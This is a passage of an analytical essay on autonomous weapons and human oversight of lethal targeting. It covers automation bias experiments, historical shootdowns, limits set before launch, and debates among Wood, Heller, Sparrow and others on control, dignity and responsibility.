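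The army could also have given analysts more time for each review. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty analysts working ten hours a day could complete in a month. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill someone, but it would allow an analyst to look at the evidence. An officer in an earlier report by the same magazines said that superiors judged his unit by how many targets it produced.

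The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is not yet evidence that AI or hurried review leads to such mistakes. ARI cites press reports that American forces used Claude within Maven, a military system that helps find targets, during the war with Iran. It also cites a letter in which senators questioned Hegseth about a school bombing. But it says it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the AI's recommendations, and it does not conclude that AI selected the school or that anyone rushed the review.

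### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many of those errors people catch. Mary Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) is mainly a review of earlier research, much of it from aviation, though it is often cited as evidence that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Cummings argues that time pressure can worsen the bias, and she advises against high levels of automation in military command because the computer will sometimes be wrong.

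In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The students had much less training than a missile crew, but they had accurate information and were not under attack.

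Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol, and had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds.

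When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to not much better than chance. A second, larger online experiment produced much the same result.

The participants had good reason to doubt their memories, because they had seen each image only briefly, and they did not know that the robot was guessing. Deferring to an adviser is sensible if the adviser is usually right. But these participants deferred to the robot even after making their own decisions first, which weakens the case for one popular safeguard, having the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's answer.

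Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice and could revise their answers. They were told the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an operator too trusting. However, the study compared people who already had different amounts of knowledge, and did not test the effect of taking a course.

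Unlike these participants, radiologists review evidence for a living. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 of them in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 45%.

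The ICRC's 2018 blog post *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* argues that people working with fast machines tend to think automatically, so they fit incomplete information into a familiar story and overlook what is missing. That describes the Vincennes crew well. Their story contradicted the computer, so removing the machine's recommendation would not remove the problem.

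### How many wrong targets get through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate the officers reported for Lavender. A reviewer who catches 20% of the wrong ones, about as good as the least experienced radiologists, stops 20 mistaken attacks and lets 80 go ahead. The table assumes that every reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 correct targets.

| Share of wrong targets caught | Wrong targets attacked | Correct targets attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
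|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 45% | 55 | 855 | 6.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

The weak reviewer still spares 20 people or buildings, which is worth doing. But commanders could easily cancel out this benefit by accepting more targets because the review reassures them. If they accept 1,250 targets instead of 1,000, 125 will be wrong and the reviewer will miss 100 of those, which is as many wrongful attacks as the original list would have led to without a reviewer.

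A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the 80 missed errors to 64 if the two reviewers' misses were independent. If both look at the same misleading screen, they may miss the same 80. In another of Skitka and Mosier's flight simulations, crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the computer had not reported and to follow its bad advice.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves, because mistakes become rarer and people are bad at noticing rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

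Better software would still help. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, and the reviewer became so inattentive that he caught just one, nine wrongful attacks would go ahead instead of 80. In this example, cutting the software's errors by 90% prevents slightly more wrongful attacks than raising the catch rate from 20% to 90%. But this works only if someone can establish that the software has improved.

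### What helps, and what fits into seconds

Training takes no time during an attack because the crew has already done it. In the same experiment with two-person crews, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice but did not help them notice problems that the computer had failed to report. Hawley wants crews to spend far longer practising on difficult cases, so that they learn when to trust a particular system.

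The Army now includes incidents like those of 2003 in Patriot training and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests when events don't follow the script. According to the ICRC post, training may work less well with AI because operators may not be able to reliably understand how it reaches its answers.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a follow-up study in 2000 that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their accuracy. But an army can easily give operators a reason to defer to an AI system instead. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the system can expect personal blame, while one who wrongly accepts its advice can blame the AI. Commanders who want honest review therefore have to protect people who reject a target in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

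Independent information would probably have helped most in the three shootdowns, but the crew must already have it in front of them. Rogers had no time to study a second console, but he could have read a label saying "climbing" on the large screen. Crowe recommended something very similar after the shootdown, and Fogarty wanted the identification device to follow the selected aircraft automatically. A call to the Sides might also have saved the airliner. It would have been possible in three minutes but probably not in ten seconds.

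Checking also uses up time that a faster machine has saved. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a missile usually arrives in less than 30 minutes. AI might detect a launch sooner, but leaders would need to verify the alarm before acting, which could take up all the time gained.

Giving each reviewer fewer cases would help in a planned campaign, but a ship under attack can't choose how many missiles arrive. Its crew can only reduce the number of false alarms by setting tighter limits beforehand.

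Holding fire unless someone approves protects people even when the reviewer is overwhelmed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a reviewer who catches 20% of errors has time to check only half of the targets. If unreviewed attacks go ahead automatically, the weapon hits 90 wrong targets, 40 that the reviewer missed and 50 that nobody checked. If unreviewed attacks wait, it hits only the 40 that the reviewer missed. Attacks on 450 correct targets also have to wait, but in a planned campaign that is often just a delay.

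The same default could be fatal on a ship with perhaps ten seconds to respond to a supersonic missile, because a supervisor who hesitates may lose the ship even if the computer was right.

ARI proposes that American law should require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after seven. But one of the studies, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), is about driving. Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people short traffic videos and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the cars. Judgements of position stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The Vincennes crew needed to know how the aircraft's height was changing, which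 may be closer to judging speed than position.

Five seconds might be enough for a supervisor to stop an attack on an obvious ambulance, but not to find out who is in an unmarked van. ARI accepts that operators need training and better displays as well as time. It would also exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, so the rule would mostly cover attacks for which five seconds is far too short.

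A supervisor who cannot prevent a mistaken launch may still be able to limit the damage. Patriot's operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and a crew that sees a suspicious launch can take the system out of automatic mode before it fires again. But they have to recognise the mistake first. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down White's jet ever knew for certain that they had hit it.

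## Can people control a fast weapon by decisions made before launch?

A crew may have only ten seconds to stop a missile but hours beforehand to decide what its guns may shoot at. People can use that time to restrict the weapon so that they don't have to review each shot or trust the weapon's norms. They can set the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the conditions under which the weapon must stop attacking.

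Suppose a drone carries four small missiles and attacks whatever matches a description its commander has chosen. To protect a ship, the commander tells it to attack only objects flying low and fast towards the ship, in one sector of open sea, for ten minutes. It must not attack anything that answers a friendly identification signal, and it must return if its navigation fails.

Some of these limits hold however badly the software misjudges what it detects. A drone with four missiles can fire at no more than four wrong targets, and at none after it has landed. Engineers can also test a timer far more easily than a trained disposition. The limit on target type is less dependable because it relies on sensors. Some conditions for breaking off an attack, such as "return after ten minutes", need only a clock, but others, such as "stop if the enemy surrenders", are norms that the weapon itself would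 have to apply.

### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report for SIPRI and the Red Cross, describes three kinds of control. The first restricts the weapon itself, including its explosive power and what it does when something fails. The second restricts its surroundings. For example, a navy can close a zone to civilian ships and aircraft, and an army can put up fences and warning signs. The third is live human supervision. At a workshop, experts tried combinations of these controls on fictional weapons at sea, on land and in the air, and found that no single combination suited them all. If an enemy might jam the supervisor's radio link, for instance, the other controls have to be tighter.

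Boulanin and colleagues want the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. That is demanding, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. They also say that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because anyone in the area who fits the target description is in danger from then on. Some lawyers say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, the commander has to judge the drone's whole flight in advance, whether it lasts ten minutes or six hours.

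### One drone over the sea and over a town

Now suppose the commander sends the same drone over a town for six hours to attack people carrying rifles. The same kinds of limits apply, but many more of the facts they depend on can change after launch.

| What can change | Ten minutes over open sea, against missiles | Six hours over a town, against armed people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the target is lawful | A missile stays a lawful target for as long as it flies | A fighter may surrender or become too badly wounded to fight |
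| Who else fits the description | A friendly jet may fly low and fast towards the ship | Police officers or residents guarding their homes may carry rifles |
| Who is nearby | An airliner or fishing boat may enter, though the crew can check for both just before launch | Families may leave a shelter or come home |
| Whether the attack still has a purpose | The missile still threatens the ship | The enemy may have left, or friendly troops may have taken the street |

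A simple model separates the effect of time from the effect of place. If important changes happen at random, an average of *r* times per hour, the chance of at least one during a flight of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose they happen on average once every two hours in the town, but once every 100 hours in the closed sector of sea.

| Chance of at least one important change | 10-minute flight | 6-hour flight |
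|---|---|---|
| Town | 8% | 95% |
| Open sea | 0.2% | 6% |

The rates are invented, but they illustrate why a time limit alone is not enough. Shortening the flight over the town greatly reduces the risk, but ten minutes there are still riskier than six hours at sea.

Careful planning can deal with some changes. If the commander forbids the drone to fire into a corridor and friendly pilots stay inside it, they are safe from it even when their identification equipment fails. But a missile flying down the corridor would also get through. Older defensive weapons have an advantage over the town drone because, as PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) points out, their user is on the spot and can notice a change and switch the weapon off.

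### When the target surrenders

A drone may lawfully kill a gunman who is firing at soldiers, but not once he has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. Limits set before launch on area, duration and number of attacks cannot protect him, because he can surrender within a minute and without leaving the street.

The description of the target might protect a fighter who surrenders. If the drone may attack only people holding rifles, he is safer once he has dropped his, but not if he holds it above his head. A narrower description, such as "people who are firing", would protect nearly everyone who surrenders, but the drone would then not attack most fighters most of the time, and it could still kill a police officer who was shooting back. Wood similarly suggests that attackers who cannot recognise the wounded may attack only people who are clearly still able to fight.

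If the description is broader, the drone has to recognise surrender by itself. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, considered this a hard problem for robots, starting with perception. Wood thinks machines can now do it reliably when the person uses a recognised sign. But the Russian soldier near Bakhmut survived because people were watching, and a drone relying on a list of signs might have missed his surrender.

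Those people also accepted his surrender and led him to their lines. A drone without a radio link cannot call anyone to collect a prisoner. The law protects the gunman only while he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. If he lowers his arms after twenty minutes and walks away, the drone would have to judge whether he is escaping or looking for someone to surrender to. If it left him alone for the rest of its flight, fighters would learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it left.

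Armies already use weapons that cannot detect a surrender. An artillery shell can be in the air for a minute, and nobody can call it back. Wood's point about reasonably available information applies to artillery attacks too. Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule, named for a German general tried for war crimes after the Second World War.

The comparison with a shell is weaker when a drone flies for six hours. Someone chose the shell's target shortly before firing, whereas the drone's commander may never have seen the man it kills. The commander also has a duty to verify targets, and Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that this means doing "everything feasible". Nobody can supervise a shell in flight, but a commander can often give a drone a video link or a shorter mission. If he could have done so but chose not to, he cannot easily claim that the information was unavailable.

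### Matching the control to the task

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that no single standard of control suits every weapon. They distinguish five levels of control, and in their view the right one depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

| Level | What the person does | When they would allow it |
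|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | Always |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts |
| 4 | Watches, and can stop the attack | Purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
| 5 | Takes no part after activation | Not allowed, unless the limits on area and time are extremely tight |

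Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and governments would have to agree on each exception. The sea drone could qualify for Level 4, but the town drone would need Level 1 or 2, partly because it circles for hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini have the same worry about the newer version of the Harpy, which can search for radars for up to nine hours, long enough for an enemy to move one next to a school.

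Amoroso and Tamburrini judge the British Brimstone missile differently depending on how it is used. If an operator identifies a line of tanks and fires several missiles at it, they count this as Level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But Brimstone can also search a "kill box" for targets that nobody has identified. They think this mode lacks a human decision, although the missile cannot circle and the box is small. The Royal Air Force found the mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had the missile modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

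Level 4 is harder to apply in the defensive cases for which they recommend it. They accept that speed can turn supervision into a formality, and control then depends mostly on the limits set beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues are slightly more permissive, and accept that some weapons aimed at objects might need no live supervisor in narrow circumstances.

ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign against autonomous weapons, proposes a useful compromise for defensive systems. The system should wait as long as it safely can for a person to decide, and fire automatically only when further delay would be too dangerous. Waiting may leave a ship no time for a second shot, but it gives the crew as much time as possible to avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft. ICRAC would never allow automatic fire at people.

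### Wood's case for control without supervision

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. Some campaigners demand human control over each attack. Wood objects that this requirement would ban missile defences and vehicle protection systems that few people oppose. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control depends on the policy loop.

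Wood returns to the anti-tank weapon that may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, which he supposes relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations. A commander can keep it away from farmland, where it might attack tractors, or use it at night, when tanks are out but farmers are probably not. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, raise the confidence level it needs, or load a list of markings it must not strike. If the weapon then destroys the armoured vehicles in the chosen map square, it has done what the commander intended, so Wood calls it "will-extending". If it hits a bulldozer despite sensible precautions, Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade at enemies in a building, knowing that civilians might be inside.

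Under Wood's conditions, users must act in good faith and understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and the weapon must not keep learning once deployed. The plan must also rest on correct facts. For example, farmers often work through the night at harvest time, and a commander who did not know this could send the weapon while they are in the fields.

A bigger difficulty is that control in Wood's sense guarantees little. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. This helps establish who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the person the bullet hits. A commander could control the town drone in this sense and still kill people who had surrendered. Wood accepts that law and ethics may rule out some autonomous weapons, or some uses of them, on other grounds.

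### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask for more. They start from a philosophical theory on which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Merely being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions:

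- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system, who has a proper moral understanding of it.

The sea drone can meet both conditions without understanding anything. The reason for attacking a missile is that it threatens the ship, which stays true as long as the missile keeps coming. Over the town, the reason for attacking the gunman disappears when he surrenders. If the drone over the town kills him anyway, tracking has failed, though tracing may still succeed because the records show who launched the drone and what he knew.

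Wood objects that we control many things that do not track our reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when he has a visit from a colleague whom the cold could make ill. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood says it is under his control and he has merely been forgetful. He adds that the law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

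He is right about the device, but *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the tracking test to the "human-AI system", which includes the people. A simple thermostat then passes if its owner notices the shivering colleague and turns up the heat. The town drone's commander cannot make a similar correction until the drone lands.

### Schwarz's objection

Wood treats a weapon as a tool that carries out its user's will. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, rejects this view for weapons that use AI. She argues that such systems also shape their users and gradually leave them less room to act as moral agents, because users tend to defer to the machine, cannot see how it reaches its results, and have too little time to think. For Schwarz, moral agency also includes being capable of mercy and feeling the weight of a decision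 to kill.

Schwarz is mainly discussing weapons that still have a person somewhere in the process, so decisions made in advance, when a commander has time to think, avoid part of her objection. But her point about opacity still applies. If he sets the target type to "tank", he needs to know what the software has learned to label as a tank, which is much harder to check than a filter for speed and direction. Schwarz cites an image-recognition program that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers deliberately chose training pictures that would produce this fault, so the example does not show how common such faults are. However, a weapon with a similar fault could attack things its commander thought he had ruled out.

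Planning can also become as thoughtless as a hurried review. A commander who accepts all the targets, areas and hours that software proposes has decided very little. Wood, who largely agrees with Schwarz here, calls software that people defer to in this way "will-offloading" and thinks it can do at least as much harm as autonomous weapons.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) complains that "meaningful" control can mean just following a checklist, or can include an engineer having written the targeting code long before the attack. He prefers "mindful" control, which requires the user to pay attention and deliberately think about the attack. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before deployment. These could give investigators evidence of how carefully the commander had thought. But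 like a living will, a directive is a poor guide to situations its writer did not foresee.

Schwarz's point about mercy matters only when the target is a person. A soldier may spare a frightened boy with a rifle whom the law would let him kill. Boulanin and colleagues note that even a weapon programmed not to attack people showing a white flag removes this discretion, unless someone supervises it and has time to intervene.

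### Where limits are enough

Limits set before launch make machine norms unnecessary when the weapon may lawfully destroy everything that could match its target description in the chosen place and time. Missile defence over a closed sector of open sea comes close to meeting this condition. The crew there would gain little from a weapon that understood the value of life, and more from better radar or a more reliable way to identify friendly aircraft.

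Tanks in an evacuated area are a harder case, because their crews may surrender. Wood's anti-tank weapon could not detect a white flag by radar, sound or vibration. If it attacks only vehicles with their engines running, a crew that knew this could save itself by switching off the engine and climbing out. If someone identified the column just before launch and the flight was short, there would be less time for a crew to surrender unnoticed.

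Limits set before launch can cap the number of people the drone kills in the town, but they cannot ensure that it spares a gunman who has just surrendered. That takes judgement at the moment of the attack. The attacker can usually wait for a person to make that judgement, and can set the drone to return if the link fails. If commanders want the drone to keep attacking without a link, the gunman's life depends on whether the drone's own norms work.

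## Does it matter whether a person or a machine does the restraining?

Suppose the drone over the town does work. With no radio link, it sees the gunman drop his rifle and raise his hands, and it spares him as reliably as a good soldier would. It makes no more mistakes of other kinds than that soldier would, either. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object to using it. Others think that if it were even slightly better than soldiers, a government that owned it would be wrong to send soldiers instead.

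### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, takes the second view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper, whereas real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and jump to conclusions. Engineers can improve sensors and software, but nobody can do much to improve human judgement under fire, so Heller expects machines eventually to obey the law of war better than soldiers.

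He thinks critics also overrate compassion, because it cannot prevent mistaken killings. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone.

His complaint about the imaginary soldier is fair, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg showed. His evidence about machines is weaker and dates from 2023 or earlier. To show that software can recognise uniforms, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy, roughly the same as people achieve. That test didn't include people hiding in smoke or disguised as someone else.

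Heller's confidence also varies within the article. At one point he sees "every reason to believe" that the weapons will match soldiers, which would make using them "ethically permissible—and legally required". In his conclusion he calls it highly likely that they will eventually obey the law better than soldiers, but he also makes the much weaker claim that this possibility is difficult to exclude. The weaker claim is a good reason for continued research, but it does not oblige anyone to use a weapon. Even the stronger claim is a forecast, and a government deciding whether to use a particular weapon needs evidence about that weapon.

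### From accuracy to permission

Heller bases the legal part of his claim on a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He argues that if a weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, a state that has the weapon must use it.

But soldiers and machines can work together. Suppose soldiers alone would make 20 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, the machine alone would make 10, and soldiers with a machine that can warn against a shot would make 6. The duty of care would then favour the combination, at least for attacks that can wait. Heller's conclusion follows only where the machine alone is better than every feasible alternative, which is most likely when there is no time for a person to take part.

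A lower error rate could also lead to more deaths. If a weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but its owner makes three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a similar one, that democracies may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers and kill fewer foreign civilians. He replies that every precise weapon of the past century has had the same effect. That is a good reason not to single out autonomous weapons, but it does not make the extra deaths acceptable.

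Heller thinks supervising a fast weapon is mostly futile, but he still wants people involved. He prefers what the engineer Mary Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target before a mission and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They do this when they are rested and have time to think. So even one of the strongest defenders of autonomous weapons moves human oversight to an earlier stage rather than letting the weapon's norms replace it. His proposal depends on tests that can establish how the weapon will behave, and nobody has yet produced such tests for norms like the drone's.

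### Killing for the right reasons

In a 2015 article that Heller quotes, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war so he can kill people he hates. He obeys every law of war, yet it would be troubling to send him if a decent soldier were available. A machine also lacks good reasons for killing, even though it feels no hatred.

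Heller replies that the people who choose what the weapon attacks make the decision, not the weapon, and that they can have excellent reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that, unlike a bullet, a weapon built to tell targets apart is not "totally inert". However, they treat the lack of good reasons as a drawback that benefits can outweigh. They say that using autonomous weapons might well be justified if it could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000. Their objection therefore matters most in close cases, such as a drone that performs only as well as a good soldier.

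The racist soldier is also a practical worry, because he obeys the law while it suits him and may commit murder once nobody is watching. A person's reasons help predict what he will do in a new situation. Similarly, a drone that spares people only because their hands are empty gets the right result for the wrong reason. Testers can look for faults like this, so evidence can settle part of the objection.

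### Dignity

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, also quoted by Heller, object on behalf of the person killed. They argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery" that does not understand what taking a life means. This objection applies to the drone over the town, even if everyone it kills is a lawful target, but not to a gun that destroys missiles.

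Heller answers that much human killing is no more personal. A crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet does not see the people below as individuals. In "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked groups of men because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. Someone about to die in an explosion usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

This shows that autonomous weapons are not uniquely undignified, but not that the older practices were acceptable. Someone who cares about dignity can consistently object to signature strikes too. Heller accepts that he cannot refute a person who thinks death by machine is worse than death by mistake. But if the drone made fewer mistakes than soldiers, that person would have to accept that banning it and leaving the killing to humans would mean more civilian deaths.

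### Who answers for the weights?

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that the least respect we owe an enemy is that someone can answer for the decision to kill him, since otherwise we treat him like vermin. He adds that the dead man's family should be able to find out who was responsible and why.

Sparrow imagines an intelligent aircraft that, without malfunctioning, bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has correctly identified that they want to surrender, but calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly face one here, because the programmers built the machine to make its own choices, the officer who sent it could not control those choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Blaming the officer anyway would mean blaming people for "actions over which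 they had no control", as Sparrow puts it in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). Sparrow concludes that this responsibility gap would make using such weapons unethical.

His argument applies only to machines that learn from experience and act on something like their own beliefs and values. He says that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical problem. He also accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

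*Autonomous Weapon Systems (2017)* replies that the programmer controls when and how a weapon learns, and can predict its general behaviour, though not every action. That is a reasonable basis for blaming a programmer who trained the weapon badly, but a weaker one if the training was careful and the weapon still did something nobody expected.

Omand's simpler answer in Engelsberg Ideas is that "the commander who set the weights" is accountable when the machine gets it wrong. But the commander could have foreseen some errors much more easily than others. Take the earlier example of a commander who sets a weight of 10 per civilian death.

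| What went wrong | Could the commander have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The weight was too low | Yes, because the commander chose it |
| The sensors miss half the people nearby | Only if testers measured this and reported it |
| A software update made the weapon mistake minibuses for troop carriers | Only if someone tested the update and passed on the result |
| The enemy began moving civilians in captured army trucks | Not the first time, unless there was a warning, but yes after a report of it |

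Omand's log would help with the first error but could mislead investigators about the second. It would show 0.5 expected deaths and a score above zero, so a bad attack would look like a correct one. Investigators would need video, witnesses or test records to find the fault. They would also need to know what the commander had been told. The kind of advance directive that *Meaningful human command* proposes could record this.

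Setting the weights also gives a commander less control over some weapons than others. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* points out that a warship is slow and mostly defensive, and has many people for each machine. Its captain can change a setting as the situation changes. An officer who launches 500 drones over a city cannot follow what is happening around each one.

### How the law treats human mistakes now

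Sparrow's responsibility gap looks less unusual when compared with how the law treats human mistakes. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, investigators had a detailed record of how people made the decision.

| Who might be liable | What the law generally requires | What happened after Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| The person who fires | Intent or knowledge, and sometimes recklessness. An honest mistake is a defence | The United States prosecuted nobody |
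| The commander | An unlawful order, or a failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about | Captain Rogers kept his command and later received a medal |
| The manufacturer | A defect, but American law largely protects companies that supply the armed forces | A court dismissed the families' claim against companies that built the ship's combat system |
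| The state | A breach of international law by its forces, usually without proof of anyone's guilty mind | The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability |

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create almost no new gap in criminal responsibility. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has committed no war crime, even if he was grossly negligent, and his commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent a crime that never happened. If a weapon makes the same mistake and nobody expected it, nobody has committed a crime either. He says the real question is whether weapons will make such errors more often than soldiers do.

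Sometimes it may be easier to find someone to convict. Heller imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. Prosecutors also do not always need to name the culprit. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, an international court held that they need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

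Heller's comparison works well for mistakes, but Sparrow's aircraft deliberately killed people it had identified as surrendering. A court can convict a pilot who does that, but if a machine does it, the killing becomes a product fault and the victims' families lose the trial they would have had. Heller would say that a weapon only carries out its programming and so cannot commit murder. That is true of the Phalanx, but it is less convincing for a weapon run by a general AI model that can write out its reasons for killing prisoners.

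A government could fill the gap by having a senior officer agree beforehand to answer for whatever a weapon does. The families would then have someone to hold responsible, but the officer might go to prison for something that nobody could have prevented. Compensation does not raise this problem, because a state can pay without anyone being guilty. A fairer system might combine automatic payment by the state with a duty on commanders to know facts such as a weapon's test results and recent accidents. A commander who ignored this information could then be punished for that failure.

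Military rules are often vague about what a commander must know. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes American policy as requiring people to keep full responsibility for lethal decisions, but that requirement does not settle how much checking is enough. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports finding no published Australian standard for judging a commander who approves an AI-recommended strike in under 90 seconds. Filler warns that confidence scores and approval steps can become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs. A page of weights could have the same effect unless the commander expects to defend each number.

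### Refusing unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and sometimes they do. When American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, many obeyed orders to shoot and a few refused. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some fleeing villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a weapon without moral judgement could not resist an immoral order in this way.

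Heller replies that engineers could build the refusal in. Arkin has proposed that changing a robot's law-of-war constraints should require two people's permission. Such a weapon could not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, whoever gave the order. Heller thinks this would improve on soldiers, who he suspects obey far more unlawful orders than they refuse.

A weapon's ability to refuse unlawful orders doesn't protect civilians if the weapon relies on a false description of its target. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson could see that the people running away were villagers. A commander planning a massacre could label everyone in a village a fighter, and the weapon would have no reason to refuse the order unless it could identify civilians independently. Soldiers believe false briefings too, but they may stop believing a briefing when they see a child.

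A massacre is also harder to carry out with soldiers because it takes many of them, and any of them may refuse. If an unlawful attack needs 20 soldiers and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it needs only two people to launch a group of drones, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but soldiers influence one another. One refusal may not stop the killing, though the soldier who refuses may become a witness. An autonomous weapon could partly replace that witness by automatically reporting every order it refuses to someone outside the chain of command.

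### Choosing not to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) discuss a different kind of refusal in *Programmed to Obey*. The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to. George Orwell once held fire in the Spanish Civil War when a half-dressed enemy ran past holding up his trousers, partly because the man looked like a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the human dignity of both the soldier and his target depends on such choices remaining possible. They worry that autonomous weapons would routinely use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. Their objection would apply even if the weapons obeyed the law perfectly.

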